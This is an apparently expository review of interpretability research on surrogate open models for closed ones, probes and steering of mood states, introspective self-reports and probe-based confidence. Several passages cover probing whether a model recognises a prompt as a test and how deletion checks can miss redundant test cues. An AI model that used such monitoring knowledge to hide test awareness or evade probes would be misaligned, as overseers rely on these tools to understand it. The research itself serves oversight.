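| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

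Within one answer class, the gap between the two kinds of fidelity largely closes, and it reverses where both models are right. The last two rows need some caution, because keeping only log-odds of one sign narrows their range, which tends to lower the correlation. Still, much of the 0.718 reflects agreement on the answer, so the headline comparison with 0.451 can't mean that models agree closely on how confident to be and disagree only about the reasons.

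Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing among surrogates. Across the 55 pairs of models, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94. A researcher can therefore screen candidates by their answers, which takes little compute, and then run the ablations on the best one.

### When Qwen's key sentence is also GPT-4o's

An average over thousands of prompts may hide a subset on which the surrogate is reliable. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such a subset using Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. For each prompt, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on the most influential sentence in the passage. They called this value the support, and it can be calculated without any data from the closed model. In the bridge example, the surrogate's support is 3.5.

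For the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. On the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. So part of Qwen's success comes from prompts where the relevant sentence is easy to spot.

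The pattern held for all six hosted targets, which Qwen matched on 76–86% of high-support prompts and 43–53% of the rest. Two hosted models typically agreed with each other on 78% of the same high-support prompts, so on these prompts Qwen predicted a hosted model's behaviour about as well as another hosted model would have. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the reliable prompts, since the match rate was 57% where Qwen was most confident and 61% elsewhere.

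Qwen answered "true" to more than four fifths of the high-support prompts, and the method worked much less well for "false" answers. A passage often makes a statement false by not mentioning something, and deleting sentences can't reveal the influence of one that isn't there. Qwen also often failed to explain errors it didn't share. On high-support prompts that a target got wrong, the two models' top sentences matched in 66–80% of cases if Qwen made the same mistake, but only in 40–49% if Qwen was right. Researchers who study a closed model because it behaves unexpectedly would often be studying errors that the open model doesn't share.

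### Reading another model's recorded calls

A surrogate can do much better on a different task. Many programs insert values such as a user's question or a retrieved document into a prompt template and act on the model's output. For security, the operator needs to know which values influenced that output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to identify them from attention.

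The surrogate processes the recorded prompt together with the output that the other model produced. The classifier receives measures of how strongly the output positions attend to the inserted value in each attention head, one of the many units in a layer that compute attention separately. It then predicts whether the value influenced the output. Xu and colleagues used four open models, Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. They treated each in turn as the closed model and used the other three as surrogates to process its calls.

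They scored the classifier by Macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for values that were used and values that were not, on a scale of 0 to 100. With Qwen as the reader, it scored 84.9 on Granite's calls, 85.3 on Gemma's and 83.2 on Nemotron's, compared with 84.1, 86.7 and 81.1 when these models read their own calls. Across all twelve combinations, the surrogate's score ranged from 4.2 points below the model's own to 3.2 points above it, and was 0.4 points below on average. Searching for the longest string shared by the value and the output scored 14.3 to 15.5 points below Qwen.

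The result seems to contradict the finding that attention predicts almost nothing about attributions. The results differ partly because Chlenski and colleagues combined the attention of all heads into a single number, while Xu and colleagues kept the heads separate and learned from labelled examples which ones mattered. When Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer, their classifier's performance fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

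The more important reason is probably that the question could be answered from the text alone. Xu and colleagues defined influence by what is visible in the text, and took their labels from three other language models that were given only the prompt, the value and the output. The three ordinary transformers even classified Nemotron's calls more accurately than Nemotron did, which would be odd if the task required knowledge of Nemotron's internals. The surrogates' success is therefore good evidence that they can analyse a closed model's recorded text, but weak evidence that they can reveal a state the text doesn't show. The experiment also included no model whose weights were actually unavailable.

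The same study found that leave-one-out ablation fails when a prompt contains the same information twice, because deleting either copy changes nothing and both appear irrelevant. When the prompt contained two extra copies of an inserted value, the AUROC of a deletion test fell to between 0.54 and 0.69, while the attention classifier's stayed at 0.99 or above. A safety test containing several redundant cues that it is a test would cause the same problem, since deleting any one cue might have no effect.

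### Borrowed confidence

Researchers first used surrogates in this way to estimate how likely a closed model is to be right. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) estimated confidence in answers from GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3, which did not return probabilities. The confidence score for each answer was the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question, even when the two answers differed.

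One test measured how accurate a closed model would be if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence scores, averaged over every possible cut-off. Across twelve question sets, using Llama's probabilities instead of the model's own stated confidence raised this average from 80.5% to 82.1% for GPT-4, from 73.5% to 76.3% for Claude-v1.3, and from 59.0% to 72.1% for GPT-3.5. Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probabilities gave 83.4%.

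Much of the gain from combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probabilities came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions, so even a tiny weight on Llama's probabilities could put those questions in a useful order. Shrivastava and colleagues also suggest that the combination helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4's correctness on each question correlated at 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but at only 0.19 with that of the smaller Llama 2 13B.

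They conclude that surrogate probabilities can estimate the "internal confidences" of models like GPT-4. The experiment doesn't show that, because it compared Llama's probabilities only with the correctness of GPT-4's answers. If Llama's probabilities are lower on hard questions, they would predict GPT-4's errors even if GPT-4 represented no uncertainty. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives evidence that predicting whether a model is right requires little access to that model's own state. It trained one language model to predict the correctness of many others, and that model was no worse at predicting the others' correctness than its own.

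A recent successor, *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), directly scores the commands that a closed-model agent issues to other software. An open model reads the agent's context and proposed command, then calculates how likely the command is in that context. If a customer requests a refund for order 4417 and the agent enters 4471, the open model should give the wrong number a low probability. A second score is the probability that the open model answers "yes" when asked whether the command is correct.

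With a large open model as scorer, the second score separated right from wrong on 139 difficult coding answers with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. On five other data sets, with the smaller Qwen3-32B as scorer, the average advantage was only 0.022. Zhao and colleagues withheld the names of the agents' models, so nobody can check whether the result still holds for the current versions.

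Two studies suggest that researchers need to test each use of a surrogate separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) ranked methods for estimating the uncertainty of models that locate elements on a screen. The ranking from an open model had an average correlation of 0.08 with the rankings from closed models, and the confidence interval included zero. The individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, so a researcher who tested only one closed model could have found the open model to be a good surrogate or a misleading one. The closed models' rankings hardly agreed with one another either.

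The direction of transfer can matter too. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), an uncertainty estimator trained on Gemma 4 worked nearly as well on Qwen 3.5 as one trained on Qwen, with an AUROC within 0.01 on every data set. The loss in AUROC was larger when transferring from Qwen to Gemma. A squared correlation between two models can't detect this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

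### Applying the test to a probe result

Suppose a researcher has a probe for test-like prompts in Qwen and wants to use Qwen as a surrogate for a closed model. She could ask both models whether each prompt is a test, then delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and measure how the log-odds of "yes" versus "no" change. High attribution fidelity, measured separately for tests and ordinary prompts, would show that the same cues drive both models' answers. As a cross-level test of the probe, she could then check whether each deletion's effect on Qwen's probe score predicts its effect on the closed model's answer.

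None of these studies has done this. Chlenski and colleagues tested attention and shifts in the final activation, but left probes, steering directions and other interventions on activations to future work. Their method attributes an answer to parts of the input, but doesn't identify the circuit (the chain of internal components) that connects the input to the answer. Models with different circuits could respond to the same cues.

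Their results also suggest that agreement may be lower in the middle layers, where researchers often fit probes. In five open models, they projected each layer's activations onto the true–false direction. Agreement on attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers and reached 0.40 only at the end. But earlier layers may represent the answer along a different direction, so the low values there don't prove that the models differ.

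Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also affects the test. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the log-odds of true and false statements moved further apart as model size increased, while in the untuned versions the log-odds stayed near zero at every size. The answers that a fidelity test compares therefore largely result from post-training.

Finally, the method requires a small set of fixed answers and a log-probability for each, which few leading closed models now return. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers works poorly when the model is confident. If the probability of "no" is 1 in 10,000, several hundred samples will probably contain no "no" at all, and the researcher can't tell whether a deletion has made that answer ten times more likely. Even when a model returns log-probabilities, they are most likely to be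 missing for its least probable answers. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, Chlenski and colleagues could typically use only 75% of the BoolQ segments, and they lost the ones where a hosted model was most certain.

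## How is a self-report checked against a probe?

A surrogate's answers can match a closed model's even if neither model's answers depend on the internal state they describe. Researchers can test that dependence in an open model, because they can ask the model about its state, read the state with a probe, and change it by steering. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used all three methods on four mood-like states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They studied eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

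### Building the probe without self-reports

If a researcher labels training examples with the model's own answers, the probe learns to predict those answers, and later agreement between probe and report is weak evidence that the report is accurate. Martorell and Bianchi instead labelled their examples by the instruction the model was given. Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under a system prompt telling it to be happy and once under one telling it to be sad. They built difference-of-means probes from these answers, but divided each entry of the direction by its variance. Without that division, a few entries with very large values would have dominated, especially in Gemma.

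They then ran three tests that did not involve the model's ratings of itself:

- **New texts.** They scored 40 short texts, half of them written to express each extreme. The two group means lay 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations apart. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Martorell and Bianchi also used the texts to choose each probe's layer.
- **Steering.** They produced pairs of answers, one steered towards each extreme, and asked a separate language model which one sounded happier (or more interested, focused or impulsive). It picked the expected answer in 63–97% of pairs, with a median of 82%.
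- **Instructed responses.** In the middle of a conversation, they asked the model to respond in the happiest way possible, deleted the instruction, and read the probe on the new response. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the probe separated the extremes in the right direction every time, and significantly in 31.

The researchers needed the last test because they had built the probes from single answers but wanted to use them in long conversations, where activations might differ.

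### From a digit to a rating

The self-report was a number. After a response, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9, and to output nothing else. A single digit is a coarse measure, as two invented conversations show:

| | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Most likely digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.2 |
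| Conversation B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.8 |

The model would usually write "5" in both, although it leans upwards in A and downwards in B. The expected value captures this by weighting each digit by its probability:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Here p(i) is the probability of digit i divided by the total probability of all ten digits. For conversation A, the sum is 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.2. In a real conversation about moving house with few possessions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "5" and its expected value was 5.29.

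The expected value also correlated more strongly with the probe score. For wellbeing, its correlation with the score at the start of the answer was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a digit sampled from the model's probabilities.

With a closed model that returns log-probabilities, a researcher can compute the expected value in the same way if the returned tokens include every digit with a noticeable probability. With a text-only API, she can ask the question many times and average the digits. In the invented example, the sampled digits have a standard deviation of 0.6, so 100 samples per conversation would give each average a standard error of 0.06, enough to tell 5.2 from 4.8. Sampling works better here than for estimating the probability of a rare "no", because an average depends mainly on the common answers. But the researcher has to sample in proportion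 to the model's own probabilities, and not every provider lets customers control this.

### Reading the probe before the question

A rating should describe the state the model was in before it was asked. Martorell and Bianchi therefore averaged the probe score over the tokens of the model's previous response. They also read the probe at the token where the answer to the rating question begins. This second reading is a poor standard on its own because the activations there also produce the rating, so the probe may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

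To isolate the effect of the question, they compared this reading with one from the start of the model's next response in the original conversation. Both readings come from a single token at the start of a response, and they differ only in whether the user has just asked for a rating or continued the conversation. They found that asking shifts the probed state. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation and never kept it in the history, so one question could not influence the answer to another.

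### Coupling, drift and topic

With a probe score and a rating for every turn, the obvious next step is to correlate them, but a plain correlation can mislead when both change over a conversation. Take two invented conversations:

| Turn | A: probe score | A: rating | B: probe score | B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Over all six points, the correlation is −0.45, because probe scores fall with each turn while ratings rise. But at every turn, conversation B has both the higher score and the higher rating. When the researcher subtracts each turn's average, the correlation becomes 1.

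That perfect correlation may be just as misleading. If A is about a rejected job application and B is about a birthday party, the topic could raise both numbers in B even if the rating doesn't depend on the internal state. If the researcher also subtracts each conversation's average, no variation remains, so these data contain no evidence of coupling beyond the difference between the conversations.

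Martorell and Bianchi handled both problems with a regression of this form:

rating = baseline + b × log(turn) + c × probe score + conversation offset + topic offset + error

The coefficient b accounts for the drift, and each conversation may also drift at its own rate. The coefficient c is the coupling, reported in standard deviations. A coupling of 0.1 means that a probe score one standard deviation higher goes with a rating 0.1 standard deviations higher. The offsets reduce the influence of topic but may not remove all of it, because this type of regression shrinks its estimates of the offsets towards zero.

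### Steering the state

To test whether the rating depends on the state, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models both ways along the probe's direction without changing the conversations. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

The effect of steering on the rating also depends on which part of the conversation researchers steer. In Llama 3B, steering only the previous response moved the probe score there by 9 to 16 times its usual spread but barely changed the later rating. Steering from the question onwards moved the rating 68–104% as much as steering the whole conversation. So in this model, the rating depended far more on activations during the question and answer than on the earlier state it was supposed to describe.

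Steering can also change a report without the model reading its own state. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) calls this causal bypassing, a term it takes from Morris and Plunkett. For example, a happiness vector might make high digits more likely in answer to any question. To detect this, researchers ask unrelated questions under the same steering.

The outcome of this check varies between models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports a test in which researchers added vectors to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and asked it either whether it had detected an injected thought or an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, steering raised the log-odds of "yes" by about the same amount for both kinds of question, with an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026),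 Lederman and Mahowald asked steered models whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The models always answered "no" without steering, but steering led them to answer "yes" in up to 12–16% of responses. By contrast, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often when steered.

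### Controls and the explanations they address

| Control | What the researcher does | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Steers with random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance would move the rating |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the probes to the ratings at random and recomputes the coupling | A rating would match its own probe this well by chance |
| Other concepts' probes | Compares the happiness rating with the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity | The rating reflects a general tone |
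| Same question about the user | Asks how happy the user seems | The rating describes the mood of the conversation |
| Second model with the transcript | Lets another model predict the rating or probe score from the text alone | Anyone could infer the answer by reading |

Steering along a probe can change a self-report without supporting grounding, because random directions may change it just as much. In Llama 1B, steering along the interest probe raised the interest rating by 0.70 points, but steering along 20 random directions moved it by up to 3.83 points. In that model, only the wellbeing probe moved the wellbeing rating more than every random direction did.

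An accurate rating can also fail some of these controls. If the model's state follows the user's mood, accurate ratings of the two should be similar. The researcher then needs conversations in which they differ, such as one where a cheerful user keeps making demands that the assistant has to refuse.

The second model raises a similar difficulty. A model computes its state from its input text, so a skilled reader of the same text may predict both the state and the report. If the second model succeeds, the report adds little information, but it may still be grounded in the state. Steering the reporting model while holding the text constant gives better evidence about grounding.

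### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets out four conditions that a model's description of its state must meet to count as introspective awareness. He tested them by steering the model with a vector for a known concept and asking whether it detected an injected "thought", a method called concept injection. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. Most of the examples below come from his study.

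| Criterion | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the description is correct | The researcher injects "constellations", and the model names constellations | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding: a different state would lead to a different description | The model reports a thought when the researcher injects one and denies it when she doesn't | A model correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training |
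| Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written | The model reports the injection before it has mentioned the concept | The model denies any injection, writes "amphitheaters" out of context, notices the odd word and changes its answer |
| Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state internally before it describes it | The model answers "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought | The model begins "I am thinking about" and adds "love" only because the researcher has stimulated that word |

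To make sure a self-report draws on the model's internal state rather than its own text, researchers often score only the first token of the answer, as in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). In a long conversation this isn't enough, because the model can still infer its mood from its earlier responses. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues prevented this in *Latent Introspection* (2026) by fixing the text of the first turn. They injected a concept vector while the model processed that turn and removed the vector before asking about the concept, so the transcript was identical with and without the injection. The model had to answer with the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list, so merely becoming more likely to write the concept's name would not have produced the right digit.

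The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. To say "yes, I notice an unexpected thought", the model must do more than name the concept. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations exceed a certain size could produce the same answer.

A self-report can be a useful measurement without meeting this criterion. A thermometer has no representation of its own temperature, but its reading depends on the temperature in a known way. Accuracy and grounding are essential if the self-report is used to estimate a probe score. Internality also matters, because if the model infers its report from its visible text, an outsider learns only what she could have read there herself.

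### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning they can report something about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out from the input. This matters for closed models because, without privileged access, an open model given the same prompt might make the self-report unnecessary.

Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have access to information about themselves that other models lack. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that each model predicted itself better than a second model given equivalent information about it could. Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuning created this ability. The model may also work out what it would answer and report that, which doesn't require inspecting its current state.

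In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to internal processes. They kept a target model fixed and trained two "explainer" models, a copy of the target and a different model, to predict the results of experiments on the target. In one task, the researchers replaced an activation in the target. The explainer received that activation and predicted whether the output would change and what it would become. In the other task, they removed a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer made the same prediction from the text alone. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

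| Task | Target | Explainer copied from the target | Other explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen) |
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama) |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% (Qwen) |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% (Llama) |

The results from replacing an activation support privileged access, but those from removing a hint are mixed, because Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did. Li and colleagues argue that Qwen is the better explainer, and point out that each model explained itself better than it explained the other. This pattern can't arise just because one target is easier to predict, since both explainers would then do better on that target. But self-simulation could produce it, because a copy of the target is likely to choose the same answer once the hint is gone. For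 someone choosing a tool, it matters more that Qwen, an outside model reading the text, outperformed Llama's own account.

Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a self-report shows introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation. In a separate study, Song, Hu and Mahowald found that models failed to report grammatical knowledge they had.

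Singh and colleagues re-examined three sets of experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model saw example sentences with labels based on its own activations and had to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored well above chance. However, the labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so the model could have succeeded by judging the sentences themselves. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels, which made its direction arbitrary, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

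In the second, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by saying that France's capital is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three classes described the strength of one of its beliefs. Singh and colleagues predicted the same classes using only the model's stored input vectors for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma 3 27B, their method was right 57% of the time for the learned belief and 50% for the contradicting one, while the model was right 48% and 42% of the time. The gaps were smaller for Llama 3 70B, where the method scored 50% and 55% and the model scored 46% and 54%.

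These two results show that the models didn't need access to their activations to succeed, but they don't rule out that the models used them. The classifier in the second experiment also learned from up to 450 examples, while the models had 30. The shuffled probe is an unusual test because its direction is arbitrary and has no name. A model that can report its uncertainty might still fail to learn such a meaningless direction from a few examples.

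The third set was Lindsey's injection experiment, in which "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had otherwise reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When the models were given a third option, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

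Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because outsiders can't steer them. They also concede that a model might monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. The experiment undermines the claim that these open models recognise tampering, but does not show whether they can report what they represent. *Latent Introspection* doesn't settle the matter either, since it did not test whether the models could distinguish an injection from a change to the input.

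### How far a probe deserves the name "ground truth"

A disagreement between a report and a probe does not by itself show that the report is wrong. Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that a probe is itself an interpretation fitted to data, and that for something like a model's preferences, there is no objective signal to calibrate it against. For example, Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the mood probes may measure expressed mood rather than a state that exists apart from the conversation. They also cite work at Anthropic in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in a text, including people the model was merely describing.

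Some internal quantities can be read directly, without a probe. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping proposes asking a model which expert its router ranked highest for a given word. Anyone with the weights can look up the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right once in 256 tries. Another such quantity is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. But ordinary training gives a model no feedback on its routing, so Geiping had to train models to report it. A correct answer about experts also would not show that the model describes its mood correctly.

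For questions about content, a state that the researcher has planted is a stronger standard than a probe's reading of a natural conversation. In Lindsey's experiments, the researcher decides whether to inject a concept, which one, and when, so each trial has a known correct answer. A model passes if it names "dust" when the researcher injects "dust" and reports nothing when the researcher injects nothing.

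A researcher can be surer of which vector she injected than of what it means to the model. Lindsey computed most of his vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words, so a vector could contain more than the concept. He also injected random vectors. Claude noticed these in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were injected at a much greater strength. Nobody could check the words Claude then offered, because nobody knows what a random vector means.

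Researchers can also create a state in a model through training. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to base their choices on randomly generated weights for different features, then asked them what the weights were. The models reported them accurately, and the researchers knew the correct answers without using a probe. But the models may have learned facts about themselves in training and recalled them, instead of observing a decision as they made it.

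Planted states also differ from those researchers usually want to study. Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training or normal use. A model might report an injected "dust" vector but not its own suspicion that a prompt is a test, or the reverse. The two standards complement each other, because a planted state tests whether reports can depend on internal states at all, while a probe, though uncertain, covers the states that arise naturally.

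### Decoders that put activations into words

Some systems produce text that resembles a self-report but comes from a different process. A trained activation decoder is a language model that receives an activation as input and describes it in words, whereas a model giving a self-report receives no activation as input. Li and colleagues trained decoders of this kind, called explainers, to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a direction from Llama into the explainer's input as if it were a token, and trained the explainer to describe the texts that activate that direction, for instance as "city names". Even when the explainer starts as a copy of Llama, training changes its weights while the target model's weights stay fixed.

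A decoder requires the target model's activations, so only the provider can use one on a closed model. A decoder trained on an open model would still require those activations, and it would also have to suit the closed model. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted where the activation would be strong, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. On ordinary activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder built from the same model scored 49.7, while one built from Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. One built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 12.6, or 33.8 after the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations.

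A decoder's text also needs checking, because the decoder may draw on its other inputs or on patterns from its training. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen explainer for the replaced-activation task without giving it the activation, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so most of its correct predictions did not require information from the activation. The labels used to train feature decoders may also be wrong, because they come from automated descriptions. Researchers therefore have to validate a decoder much as they validate a probe, by changing the activation and checking that the description changes with it.

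## Does stated confidence match the confidence that probes read?

When a mood rating and a mood probe disagree, researchers have no independent way to tell which is wrong. Confidence is easier to test because they can check whether the model's answers are correct. They ask the model thousands of questions with known answers, record how confident it claims to be, read a probe on the same responses, and score both against the answer key. The scores show how well stated confidence and the probe reading each predict correctness. They don't reveal the model's internal state, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer or guess a right one.

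### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

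Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating a confidence of 0.9 on five of them (group A) and 0.5 on the other five (group B). It gets three right in group A and two in group B. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The table also includes a probe and a rule that always gives 0.5.

| Source | Group A (3 of 5 right) | Group B (2 of 5 right) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
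|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Probe | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Constant rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The probe is perfectly calibrated and the stated confidence is not, but they rank the ten answers identically. A user who knows that a stated 0.9 from this model means a 60% chance of being right doesn't need the probe. The constant rule also has an ECE of 0, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a measure can tell right answers from wrong ones.

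### Probes compared with stated probabilities

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an open model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. The model ends each forecast with the probability that its answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the answer would prove correct, then compared the probe's predictions with the stated probabilities on 3,020 new forecasts. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The model was overconfident mainly in the upper half of the scale. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44%.

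In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for factual questions. They trained a probe on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and also tested it on other sets, including EntityQuestions and NQ-open.

| Study | Model and questions | Stated: ECE | Probe: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
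| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |

For the specialised forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence but no better at ranking answers. For the other models, the probe was also better at ranking, although reasoning that already contained the answer or a probability could have helped it. When Sarfati and colleagues removed responses with such reasoning, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash included zero.

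The comparison of ECEs gives the probe an advantage, because researchers train it on thousands of answers marked right or wrong but use the model's stated confidence unadjusted. A fairer comparison also uses marked answers to recalibrate the stated confidence, for instance by replacing 0.93 with 0.70. Sarfati and colleagues tried this on competition maths with a Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated statements had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked the answers better than any alternative.

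However, recalibration often fails on new kinds of questions. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, the ECE there fell from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other question sets, the same correction lowered the average ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) extended the comparison to five open models and three domains. After the models had answered, the probes' ECE was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 in factual recall, 0.18 in logic and 0.06 in maths. Their AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07, respectively.

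Kale also collected stated confidence from two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In maths, asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it lowered their average ECE from 0.29 to 0.21 and raised their AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77. In the open models, the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. In logic, however, the closed models' AUROC was higher before they answered, at 0.73. The maths result suggests that results from small open models may understate how well a closed model's stated confidence separates right from wrong answers.

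A model's stated probability can be badly calibrated and still respond to the same evidence as the probe score. Sarfati and colleagues tested 1,792 cases in which they removed an article from the forecaster's prompt or inserted a misleading one. The stated probability and the probe score moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The written reasoning followed the forecast less closely. In 107 of the 460 cases where removing an article shifted the forecast by more than 0.05, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

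### Planted errors that the models don't mention

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in chains of two to four arithmetic steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied, and let the model continue. In Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe separated corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It still scored above 0.91 on types of error left out of its training.

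The models' answers showed almost no sign of this. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave only scores at the top or bottom of the scale, and answers scored at the top were wrong about as often as those scored at the bottom.

The probe score didn't predict wrong answers either, so this result doesn't show that a model knows its answer is wrong and conceals it. Among the corrupted chains, the score's AUROC for predicting which ones would spoil the final answer was 0.47 to 0.53, about chance. A model can represent an inconsistency in its context without representing that it is about to fail. These values are rough because the models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error, which left few correct answers to spoil. A probe trained to predict failure might have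 done better than one trained to detect the planted errors.

### Reworded questions and repeated samples

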